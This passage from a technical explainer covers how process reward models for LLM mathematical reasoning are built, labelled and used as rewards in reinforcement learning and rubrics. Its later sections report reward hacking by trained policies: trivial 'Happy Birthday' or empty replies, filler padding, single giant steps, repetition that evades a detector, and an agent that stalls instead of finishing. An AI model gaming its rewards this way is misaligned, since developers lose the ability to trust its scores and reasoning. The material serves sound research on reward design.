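Writing more continuations makes soft labels more precise but can make hard labels worse. If each continuation has a chance p of recovering from a false step, then with N continuations the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.125, this is 41% with four continuations, 66% with eight and over 99% with 64. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. With Llama-2-70B as the completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at four continuations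 and less accurate with more, while soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. PRMs trained on either kind of label performed about equally well, so they used hard labels for convenience.

The labels are cheap compared with human ones, but producing them still takes a lot of computation. At eight continuations per step, a ten-step trace needs 80, and Math-Shepherd has about 440,000 traces. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes OmegaPRM, which reduces the computation by using divide and conquer to find the first mistake. Testing the middle step of a trace shows which half to search next, so a 16-step trace needs about four tests instead of 16.

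Math-Shepherd's PRM chose a right answer for 44.5% of 500 MATH problems when given 256 traces per problem from a Llama-2-70B model, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for a majority vote. It also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K. But Math-Shepherd has four times as much data as PRM800K, and its training traces come from models more like the one under test, so this result doesn't show that its labels are better.

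### Monte Carlo, judge and human labels compared

Alibaba's Qwen team ran a more careful comparison after a PRM trained on its own Monte Carlo labels proved poor at locating mistakes. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on several sets of labels. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct produced the judge labels by checking each step of the same 860,000 traces that the team had labelled by Monte Carlo.

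The table gives F1 scores on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake, with separate columns for its easiest and hardest sources. The last column shows how often the PRM picked a correct answer from eight traces, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Labels | Training samples | ProcessBench average | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 64.3% |
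| Monte Carlo (Qwen) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Judge model (Qwen) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Human labels were the best for finding mistakes, even with less than a third as much data as either set of Qwen labels. They also worked well on Omni-MATH, although the annotators had only seen MATH problems. Monte Carlo labels gave the best results on GSM8K, where a competent completer rarely fails after a valid step. The completer must fail often on Omni-MATH, and the PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels accepted only 54.4% of the error-free traces there, compared with 91.2% on GSM8K. This PRM seems to have learned to flag errors more readily on hard problems.

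The fairest comparison is between judge and Monte Carlo labels, because the traces are identical. The human labels differ in their problems and traces as well as in who made them. ProcessBench also suits the human labels, because its experts marked the first mistake, as the PRM800K annotators did.

In the last column, the order of the Qwen and human labels is reversed. The differences are small, and a majority vote among the eight traces scored 66.2%, higher than any of these PRMs. But a reversal makes sense, because choosing trace B counts as a success when only the answer matters. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels has learned to predict which traces will reach the correct answer, and it is not penalized here for overlooking an invalid step. This may also be why Math-Shepherd beat PRM800K in its own test.

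ProcessBench includes 521 traces that, like trace B, reach the right answer despite a mistake in the steps. By the percentages Zhang and colleagues report, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the mistake in 19 of them, and the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels found it in 174. Human labels are clearly better for this, though the PRM trained on them still missed two-thirds of the mistakes.

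Zhang and colleagues say that Monte Carlo labels make a PRM more like a value model, which predicts eventual success. They therefore recommend ranking traces by the score of the last step, since it makes little sense to multiply several forecasts of the same outcome. This helped with the PRMs they trained on their own Monte Carlo labels. In their appendix, however, multiplying the step scores worked slightly better than using the last score for three PRMs that other teams had trained on such labels.

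They also found that four public PRMs gave the final line of a trace its lowest score in over 40% of cases. When a trace's score is the product or minimum of its step scores, the lowest step score has the most influence, so these PRMs were often ranking traces by their answers, as an ORM would.

### Keeping labels that two methods agree on

The Qwen team's remedy was a consensus filter, which keeps a trace only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge model's labels agree on where the first mistake is. It kept about 40% of the 860,000 traces. A PRM trained on the remaining traces did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on judge labels for the full set.

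The filter drops traces but does not correct any labels. If the judge flags the cancelled 6s in trace B, it disagrees with the Monte Carlo labels, which show no mistake, and the filter drops the trace. If the judge misses them too, the trace stays in the data as an example of sound reasoning. The filter would also drop trace C. Its second step has a hard label of 1, so the Monte Carlo labels put the first mistake at "about 67", one line later than the judge would. The mistakes that remain after filtering are mostly those after which the completer never reached the correct answer.

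Zhang and colleagues compared hard and soft labels in a larger run with 3 million traces, half of which remained after filtering. There was little difference before filtering, but hard labels were much better afterwards. They suggest that soft labels blur the distinction the PRM has to learn, because a valid step on a hard problem might get 0.3. Requiring more successes before a step counted as correct made the PRM steadily worse. The best rule rejected a step only when all eight continuations failed, so rejecting valid steps apparently does more harm than accepting a few mistakes. Under this rule, the step that scored 1/3 in trace C would count as correct.

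The finished 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the one trained on human labels, and its 67.6% on the best-of-8 test beat the majority vote. It also found the mistake in 290 of the 521 traces that reached the right answer despite one. This is impressive because its training data had lost many examples of that kind, and it suggests that a PRM can learn to recognize invalid steps from mistakes that led to wrong answers. But it had 1.5 million training samples, over five times as many as PRM800K supplied. The comparison didn't include a PRM trained on that many human labels, so human labels might still be better than the same number of these.

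### Correcting the labels

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to repair Monte Carlo labels instead of discarding them. They first found that, on part of PRM800K's test set, hard labels from eight continuations matched human labels only 61% to 67% of the time, depending on the completer. That is far below the 86% in Math-Shepherd, probably because the problems were harder. Labels from a 32-billion-parameter completer were no more accurate than those from a 1.5-billion-parameter completer trained for mathematics. A stronger completer reaches the correct answer more often from valid steps, but it also recovers from more mistakes, which are then labelled as correct steps.

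To handle these recoveries, the first repair uses a judge model to check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step under test. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In trace C, the continuation that points out the three 16s would count as a failure, so the hard label would change from 1 to 0. With a small judge, agreement with the human labels rose to between 67% and 69%.

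Trace B would keep its label of 1, because its continuations go from 1/4 to 50 without revisiting the earlier steps. The repair works only when a continuation has something to correct.

The second repair happens during training. Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the improved labels, have it score the same steps, and replace a label with the PRM's score when the two differ by more than a threshold. They do this three times, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1. For example, if a valid step has a label of 0 because every continuation failed, and the PRM scores it 0.8, the new label is 0.8.

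This could help with trace B, if the PRM has learned from other traces to give digit cancelling a low score. But because the PRM is correcting its own training labels, its confident errors can spread to more of them. The method depends on the first repair removing enough errors that the PRM is right more often than the labels it replaces.

A PRM trained on 128,000 traces with plain Monte Carlo labels scored 30.4 on ProcessBench. The first repair raised the score to 44.3, and the second raised it to 57.4. In one example, a trace treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 times 37. The PRM trained on plain labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final PRM scored it 35.8.

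The PRM's final score, reached without training on human labels, is about the same as the Qwen team got from PRM800K but 16 points below that team's filtered PRM. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the amount of data. This is plausible because their scores were still rising at 128,000 traces, but they haven't trained on a larger set. When used to choose among eight traces from a 14-billion-parameter model, their PRM did no better than a majority vote (75.9% and 75.8%).

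### Labels from planning problems

A program can label a step exactly if it knows the rules of the problem. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, use puzzles written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language that specifies a starting state, a goal and the actions allowed in each state. In one type of puzzle, a ferry has to deliver cars to several places but can carry only one at a time. Planning software checks each action and gives it one of five rewards:

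| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules, such as loading a second car | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Has to be undone, such as sailing off without the car | 0.5 |
| Is allowed, but is not on any shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Is on a shortest plan | 1 |

The program tries random actions in each state, labels them, and takes the best action to reach the next state. Templates turn the actions into English. The program produced about a million labelled steps from 14,714 problems of eleven types, running on ordinary processors without a language model.

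These rewards combine validity with progress. A reward of 0 means that a step is invalid, and the other values depend on how much a valid step helps. Unlike Monte Carlo labels, these rewards don't depend on the skill of a completer.

Pisano and Navigli mixed the planning data with existing training sets in equal amounts and further trained the Qwen team's finished PRM on the mixture. "Other subjects" in the table is the average F1 for finding mistakes in biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic on the MR-Ben benchmark.

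| Starting data or model | ProcessBench, before and after | Other subjects, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 30.4 / 44.0 | 4.6 / 18.4 |
| PRM800K | 60.6 / 62.9 | 27.6 / 33.5 |
| Qwen's filtered PRM | 73.5 / 73.6 | 28.2 / 31.8 |

The paper reports an average relative gain of 13.4% on ProcessBench, but nearly all of it comes from Math-Shepherd, whose score rose by 45%. The planning data did little for PRMs that were already good at mathematics. It also could not replace mathematical traces, since training on planning data alone gave a score of only 18.4.

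The results in other subjects are more interesting, because PRMs trained only on mathematics do badly there and human labels are scarce. But the mixed training sets were twice as large as the originals, and no control used extra data of another kind, so some of the gain may come simply from more training.

Other formal systems can also supply exact labels. Zheng and colleagues mention FOVER, which uses theorem-proving software to mark errors. These methods work only on problems that can be stated formally, which excludes most of what people ask models to reason about.

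### What human labels are still good for

Developers who want to pick correct answers from a set of traces have little reason to pay for human step labels. These labels had no advantage in the Qwen comparison, and Monte Carlo labels worked better even for finding mistakes in GSM8K. A developer may also want to know whether a step is promising, for example to guide a search or to reward progress during reinforcement learning.

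Human labels are more useful for invalid steps that don't make the final answer wrong. They also work for proofs and other problems with no known answer, where Monte Carlo labelling needs something else, such as a rubric, to grade the continuations. Developers may also be able to get more out of the human labels they already have. In Pisano and Navigli's experiments with a Llama model trained on PRM800K, the ProcessBench score rose from 45.3 to 46.9 when they kept "neutral" as a separate level, instead of counting it as correct, and had the model predict the level as a number.

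It would make sense to have annotators check the traces on which the automatic methods disagree. The Qwen filter discarded more than half of its first set of traces because of such disagreement, and the discarded traces should include many like trace B, in which the judge marks a step wrong even though it leads to the right answer. A person could decide whether the judge was right. ActPRM, another method in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, already sends annotators only the cases where the automatic signals are uncertain. These cases will be harder than average, and the experts who labelled ProcessBench often disagreed about its hardest problems, so a developer would probably need several opinions on each trace.

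## Step scores as the reward in reinforcement learning

The PRMs in the previous two sections mostly ranked traces that a policy had already written. A developer can also use step scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that the policy learns to write steps that score well. This should help with credit assignment, because every step gets its own reward. The method also works on problems with no known answer.

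Training is a much harder test of a PRM than ranking. Suppose a PRM overrates an unusual kind of trace that the policy generates once in 50,000 attempts. Someone who ranks 1,860 traces for a problem, as Lightman and colleagues did, will probably not see one. A training run with 500 updates of 512 traces each will produce about five. Each gets a high reward, which makes the next one more likely, and eventually the policy may generate little else. The PRM is also least reliable on such traces, because nothing like them appeared in its training data. The KL penalty slows this drift but also slows useful learning.

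*Reward Under Attack* (2026) notes that reward models' flaws generally grow under this kind of pressure and that researchers have studied PRMs much less than models that score whole responses.

### The sum and the minimum

Reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards. The return for step t, which determines how strongly the update pushes that step up or down, is

G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_n,

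sometimes with a discount on later rewards. With the step scores that our invented PRM gave earlier, trace A gets 0.98 + 0.95 + 0.97 = 2.90 and trace B gets 0.98 + 0.10 + 0.60 = 1.68. But suppose the policy pads trace B with three filler lines, such as "Let's think carefully about the ratio", and the PRM gives each of them 0.95:

| Trace | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
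| B | 1.68 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| B with three filler steps | 4.53 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

Summing the step scores ranks the padded trace B above trace A, even though the padding didn't improve B's reasoning. Averaging them ranks A first, but padding still raises B's score. Taking the minimum doesn't reward padding, because an extra step can never raise the minimum. But a policy may then gain by writing as little as possible, since removing a step can never lower its score.

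Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a training method around the minimum. If w is the position of the lowest-scoring step, the return becomes

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) for t ≤ w, and 0 for t > w.

In trace B, the first line and "Cancel the 6s" both get 0.10, and the answer gets 0. In trace A, the first two lines get 0.95. The update compares traces for the same problem, so it favours dividing by 16 over cancelling the 6s. The two traces push the shared first line in opposite directions, and these pushes roughly offset each other. The method loses some precision because a correct line before a mistake gets the same return as the mistake. Cheng and colleagues justify this by arguing that the earlier steps led the policy to the bad one.

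In practice they keep the usual sum but first multiply each score by a weight:

weight of step i = exp(−r_i / T) / Σ exp(−r_j / T),

with T set to 0.1. In trace B, about 99% of the weight falls on "Cancel the 6s", so the weighted sum is close to the minimum.

### What happened in training

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, so its scores are based on human step labels. They used the PRM to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems from the MATH benchmark.

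When the step scores were summed, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before training. The PRM had given its highest scores to lines that planned or discussed the solution, since such lines are rarely incorrect. Calculations had received lower scores, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything.

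Training went much better with the minimum. The table shows average accuracy on the same benchmarks. "Both" means PRM scores on every problem plus final-answer checks on a tenth of them.

| Starting model | Untrained | PRM scores | Final answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |

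(The paper gives 49.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRM scores, but the five results it lists average 48.3%.)

Training with PRM scores alone therefore worked about as well as training with answer checks, and it took about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. This is impressive for human labels collected in 2023, because the reward included no check of the policy's final answers.

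But these results call for some caution, because the scores come from the best saved version of each model, and identifying that version requires checking answers. The 53.3% also depends heavily on AMC23, a test of 40 problems, where the model trained on both rewards solved 33 and the model trained on PRM scores solved 24. The two models' averages over the other four benchmarks were less than a point apart. The lead was broader for the other two starting models.

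Some of the gain from PRM scores may come from the choice of Qwen models rather than from the PRM. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that Qwen2.5-Math models improve substantially even when the rewards are random or wrong, while Llama and OLMo models don't. The collapse with the sum shows that a bad reward can still hurt Qwen models.

### "Happy Birthday"

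Using the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. After about 270 updates with PRM scores alone, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the PRM's scores kept rising. The policy had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied only on the PRM.

The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point. "Happy Birthday" contains no mathematical mistake, and its score can't reflect that no solution will follow. A trace whose only step is harmless also has a high minimum step score.

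In another version of the method, the policy put its whole solution into a single step. Cheng and colleagues had compared each trace's rewards with a per-step average, which penalised traces with more steps even when their total scores were equal. They fixed this by averaging over tokens instead.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports both kinds of hacking in separate experiments. A policy trained on one PRM's scores learned to give trivial replies. Changing the reward model eliminated the trivial replies, but the policy then wrote the full solution as a single long step. The policy also hacked the paper's own PRM, which is trained without step labels, but took substantially longer to do so.

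Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems stopped the empty replies in Cheng and colleagues' main experiments, because a reply like "Happy Birthday" fails the check. But when they doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, training collapsed at update 365. A few long, highly repetitive traces had reached right answers, so the answer check rewarded them, and the PRM's training data contained no such repetition. The collapse came within five updates of the first such trace. Withholding reward from traces that a repetition detector flagged didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

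### Rewarding progress

A different way to discourage filler is to reward a step only for the difference it makes. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, define the reward for step t as

A_t = Q_t − Q_{t−1},

where Q_t is the chance of reaching the right answer after step t. This is the advantage from the discussion of single-step preference pairs, where dividing by 16 earned 0.30 and writing that 16/64 is 1/3 earned −0.55. A filler line leaves the chance of success unchanged and earns nothing. Adding up these rewards is safe, because the total is always the final chance minus the starting chance, however many steps the policy writes.

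Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the chance of success itself. The policy learned to begin its solutions with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" because that line earned a reward, even though it brought the solution no closer. In one example, the policy then gave 104,005 as the number of four-person committees that a club of 25 people can form, instead of 12,650.

The chance of success depends on which model continues the trace. If progress is measured by the policy's own chance of success, the progress reward adds nothing, because ordinary reinforcement learning already credits a step, on average, with the change it makes to that chance. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a separate model, called the prover.

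A very weak prover fails whatever the step, and a very strong one succeeds even after a useless step, so neither can tell good steps from bad ones. One way to adjust a prover's strength is to give it K attempts and count a success if any attempt succeeds. This changes the chance of success from Q to

1 − (1 − Q)^K.

Suppose a step raises Q from 20% to 50%. With four attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 59% to 94%, so the step's score is 0.35, compared with 0.30 for one attempt. With 32 attempts, the chance was already 99.9% before the step, so the score is almost zero. When Setlur and colleagues used progress to guide a search with a 2-billion-parameter model, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

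For reinforcement learning, they trained a model to predict the prover's progress from Monte Carlo continuations, then gave each step the reward

Q(policy) + α · A(prover).

The first term is the policy's own chance of success, which comes from the outcome reward, and α sets the weight of progress. They tested this on MATH problems with Gemma models of 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. Earlier PRMs with automatic labels had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%.

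The smaller model was the better prover for both policies, although both policies soon became stronger than it. This fits a theorem in the paper, by which a prover helps more when its progress scores vary more between the steps the policy might write, as long as those scores don't conflict too much with the policy's own chances of success. A prover can meet these conditions without being good at mathematics.

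Progress rewards also kept the policy's attempts more varied. An outcome reward makes every step of a failed trace less likely, including the useful ones, whereas a progress reward can still make the useful steps more likely. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model trained on outcome rewards solved fewer problems than the SFT model it came from. The model trained with progress rewards solved more problems than the outcome-trained model at every number of attempts up to 128.

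Progress rewards don't penalize the invalid step in trace B, since cancelling the 6s earns the same 0.30 as dividing by 16. Setlur and colleagues accept this, arguing that step rewards shouldn't mainly measure correctness because a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer. That is reasonable if only the answer matters. A developer who wants sound reasoning needs a reward that depends on whether each step is valid, and human labels are currently one of the better sources for such a reward.

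### DeepSeek's objections

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained its best-known reasoning model, and lists PRMs among the things that didn't work. It gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels don't scale.
- A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates the whole process.

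The paper says that PRMs are good at ranking responses and guiding a search, but concludes that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were small compared with the extra computation. It gives no measurements for this conclusion, and adds that the failure doesn't show that PRMs can't work.

Later results partly support the worry about defining steps. A policy that chooses its own line breaks also chooses what the PRM treats as a step, which led to the single enormous steps. The problem is smaller for agents because their work is already divided into turns. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trains a video-editing agent and scores each turn as a step.

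The worry about labels now looks too pessimistic. Cheng and colleagues got useful rewards from PRM800K, which was already public when DeepSeek trained R1, and automatic labels have improved since then. But a better PRM may not improve the policy much. Gan and colleagues report that using their PRM, which allows for repairs, gave an average gain of 2.1% in reinforcement learning over the Qwen team's PRM.

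DeepSeek was mostly right about reward hacking. In the video-editing experiments, the agent's process reward kept rising after update 30 while its outcome reward fell. The agent had learned to keep gathering evidence with its tools and often stopped before committing to a result. However, learned rewards in general have this problem. DeepSeek also saw it with a reward model for helpfulness, whose scores rose during training while the policy got worse at programming contests.

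### Writing a check before scoring

A PRM that wrote out its reasoning might notice that "Happy Birthday" doesn't solve the problem. The survey by Zheng and colleagues calls these models generative PRMs. Given problem x and the steps so far, the PRM first writes a critique z_t and then gives a score that depends on the critique:

z_t ~ p(z | x, s_1, …, s_t), then r_t = h(x, s_1, …, s_t, z_t).

The score is often the probability that the PRM outputs "yes" rather than "no" when prompted to judge whether the step is correct. For "Cancel the 6s", the critique might show that the same method wrongly turns 12/24 into 1/4, which would make "no" much more likely.

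Cheng and colleagues suggested using generative PRMs to fix the empty replies but didn't test them. Zheng and colleagues describe two methods that have since used them in reinforcement learning, CAPO and a PRM that scores groups of steps as single thoughts. Their survey gives no results for either, so it isn't clear how well these PRMs resist hacking. They also take a lot of compute. If each policy update uses 512 traces of ten steps, the PRM has to write 5,120 critiques per update.

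A judge that reads for meaning can still miss obvious tricks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques, with a reward for matching human ones. The model wrote far too many critiques when the reward measured only how many of the human points it covered. Penalising irrelevant points as well worked for a while, but late in a long run the model began repeating identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then changed the judge's prompt to make it check for repetition first. This is a sensible fix, but it only deals with a trick they had already noticed.

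### Updating the PRM and mixing rewards

A developer could also keep retraining the PRM on the policy's latest traces, so it learns to reject each new trick. This is hard with human labels, because annotators would have to label new traces throughout the run. Cheng and colleagues left this retraining to future work, and Setlur and colleagues could not test a prover that changes during training, though they expected it to help.

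PRIME, a method from 2025, updates its reward model during training. It infers step rewards from checked answers, so it needs known answers but not step labels. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a PRIME model averaged 48.9%, about the same as their own model trained on final answers alone. Different teams trained the two models on different data, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether updating the reward model helps by itself.

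Mixing step scores with verifiable rewards has the best support so far, although the benefits vary. The video-editing study reduced the weight of its process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30, before the hacking began. The agent then scored 0.568 on the first three types of task, compared with 0.559 for outcome rewards alone. These scores are nearly equal, so the schedule mostly prevented harm.

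Other methods limit the PRM's role further. Gan and colleagues describe *VeriGate*, which uses the PRM only when outcome rewards give no signal, for example when every attempt at a problem fails. PROF, another method in Zheng and colleagues' survey, uses step scores to filter the training traces. It removes traces whose steps and outcome conflict, such as a right answer with badly scored steps, and ranks right and wrong answers separately to keep the data balanced. PROF could therefore drop trace B without rewarding the policy for a high step score. This seems a promising use of human step labels, because a policy gains less from exploiting the PRM's errors. A policy could still benefit if the PRM missed its mistakes, because the filter would keep those traces.

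### How common step rewards are

Step rewards are common in research papers but still rare in the published training recipes for large reasoning models. In September 2026, Gan and colleagues described final-answer correctness as the typical reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. No one seems to have systematically counted how often step rewards are used, and several leading companies publish too little about their rewards for outsiders to tell what they use.

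DeepSeek's recipes show the usual pattern. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules and code tests for questions that a program can check, and a reward model that scores the whole response for other questions. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards in R1's reasoning stage. In the final stage, after the model's reasoning was well established, the company kept those rewards for reasoning problems and added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety.

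## Scoring reasoning against rubrics

A program can check that a trace ends with the answer 50, but not that medical advice is safe or that a proof is complete. A reward model can score such responses, but it gives one number and no reasons. A rubric, like those teachers have long used to mark essays, splits the judgement into written criteria, often weighted, that a judge can check one at a time.

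A rubric for the tile problem might have three criteria: the trace answers 50, writes the blue share as 16/64, and reduces the fraction by dividing both numbers by a common factor. A program can check the first criterion by comparing numbers and the second by searching for the fraction. The third needs a judge model, because people describe a valid reduction in many ways. The judge should accept "both are multiples of 16" but not "cancel the 6s". A rubric can therefore combine verifiable rewards with a judge model's scores. The same criteria can also determine the winner of a preference pair.

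### Two early rubrics

OpenAI's rule-based rewards, published in 2024, used criteria of this kind to train a model to refuse unsafe requests properly. The researchers wrote short statements that are true or false of a response, such as that it contains a brief apology or that it is judgmental. They also wrote rules for which statements should hold for each type of request. During reinforcement learning, a judge model estimated whether each statement was true, and the training program added a weighted sum of the estimates to an ordinary reward model's score. If the company decides its model apologises too much, it can edit a rule instead of paying for new comparisons.

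HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has much more specific criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as pairing 5,000 health conversations with about 48,000 criteria that clinicians wrote, roughly ten per conversation. A GPT-4 model judges whether a response meets them. OpenAI built HealthBench to test models, but developers can use the same sort of criteria as a reward.

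*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, puts the two in the same class. Both are lists of yes-or-no items about a model's final response.

### Getting criteria from human reasoning

Few developers can pay physicians to write ten criteria for every training prompt. It is cheaper to have a language model extract the criteria from an expert's solution. Gunjal and colleagues give the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The reference answer uses a formula to get 780 units, then recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The extracted rubric gives the most weight to using the formula and recommending 150, and slightly less to explaining why the first dose is only partial. A model trained with this rubric can earn credit for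 giving the physician's reasons in its own words.

The extracted rubric can only be as complete as the solution, though, and experts skip steps. From "16/64 = 1/4, so 50", a model could easily extract the criteria "states that the share is 1/4" and "answers 50", both of which trace B meets. The solution doesn't mention dividing by a common factor, so nothing in it suggests a criterion that would catch the cancelled 6s.

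Experts can also grade examples and explain their grades. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach at Vanguard, an investment company, for a small model that rewrites users' questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 and explained each grade. The explanations covered four qualities, which became the criteria: preserving what the user wanted to know (weight 0.35), keeping names and other key details (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). A judge model then scored every new rewrite on these criteria.

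Before training, the team checked that the judge's scores separated good rewrites from bad ones and ranked them as the experts had. This is a sensible precaution that few rubric projects seem to take. But the check seems to have used the same sample that supplied the criteria, so it couldn't show whether the experts would have named a fifth quality if they had seen more examples.

A fourth source is the faults that appear in training. Researchers can read a trained model's outputs, work out how it earns undeserved rewards, and write criteria against those exploits. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics built this way from records of past failures, and the work on "miracle steps" below is a good example.

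### The weighted sum

Suppose a rubric for prompt x has k criteria. Criterion j has weight w_j, and c_j(x, y) is 1 if response y meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues define the reward as

r(x, y) = Σ w_j · c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j,

with both sums running from j = 1 to k. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so that a prompt with twenty criteria doesn't count for more than a prompt with seven.

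Here are the scores for the tile problem:

| Criterion | Weight | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 50 | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Writes 16/64 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reduces by a common factor | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Reward | | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Without the third criterion, trace B would score 7/7 = 1.0, the same as trace A. The formula penalises a mistake only if a criterion covers it.

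Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is a rubric reward with one criterion. If k is 1, the weight cancels and the reward is c_1(x, y), which is 1 when the answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Rubrics therefore extend answer checking, and a developer can start with an answer check and add criteria.

Their alternative to adding up the scores is to have the judge model read the whole rubric, with each criterion labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and give the response one overall rating from 1 to 10. A judge might give trace B only 3 out of 10 on the grounds that an invalid step ruins a solution. With an overall rating, nobody has to choose numerical weights, but it is harder to see why a response got its score.

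### What training on rubrics achieved

Gunjal and colleagues built two sets of about 20,000 questions each, one in medicine and one in science. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers, averaging 7.5 criteria per question. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 responses per question and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on ratings the judge gave without a rubric.

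The overall judgement worked best, beating ratings without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These gains are relative, so a rise from 20% to 26.2% would count as 31%. Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being concise and free of factual errors.

The HealthBench result is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4o-mini graded responses in both training and testing. A model that had learned to write responses GPT-4o-mini scores highly would also have done well. GPQA-Diamond mostly avoids this problem because its answers are either right or wrong, and the gain there was much smaller.

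In a second experiment, the team trained on HealthBench's own prompts and held out 1,000 for testing. This allowed a comparison between several uses of the same kind of expert knowledge:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on the experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics from a model that hadn't seen the reference answer | 32.0% |
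| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model extracted from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Training models to copy the experts' answers gave the worst result, and training them with criteria extracted from such answers gave the best. This fits the earlier evidence that SFT on expert solutions can teach the wrong things. However, the test also uses rubrics, so models trained on rubrics had practice at something very similar.

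These results suggest that a model given a good answer can write criteria about as useful as a physician's, and that it does worse without the answer. They don't establish that extracted rubrics are better than physicians' rubrics. What appears to be the same training setup scores 35.9% in one table and 37.2% in another, so differences of about a point may be noise. Gunjal and colleagues also say that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed rating against a reference answer, but the rubric method scored 32.0% and the reference method 31.7%.

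### Scoring the response or the reasoning

All of these rubrics apply to the final response. Some criteria cover reasoning, such as the bicarbonate rubric's requirement for the calculation steps, but only the reasoning shown in the response. If a model works out the tile problem between its reasoning markers and then replies "50 tiles", a rubric for the response can't distinguish trace A from trace B.

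Chen and colleagues distinguish these output-level rubrics from process-level rubrics, which apply to the intermediate steps. A developer who wants to reward sound steps has to show them to a grader, though some researchers think graders shouldn't see a model's private reasoning at all.

A process-level rubric lists what the judge should look for in a specific problem, whereas a PRM relies on its training to recognize mistakes. However, the judge usually gives one score for the whole trace, so this method loses the PRM's step-by-step credit assignment.

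### Miracle steps

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, which reported the earlier finding that many right answers come from wrong reasoning, also proposes a fix. Four annotators first read traces from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on final answers, and sorted those with right answers but flawed reasoning into six types. One type is numerical coincidence, and the paper's example is cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4.

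In a miracle step, the trace jumps to a correct result that doesn't follow from anything before it. One model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and gave the correct answer, x = 73, in the next line.

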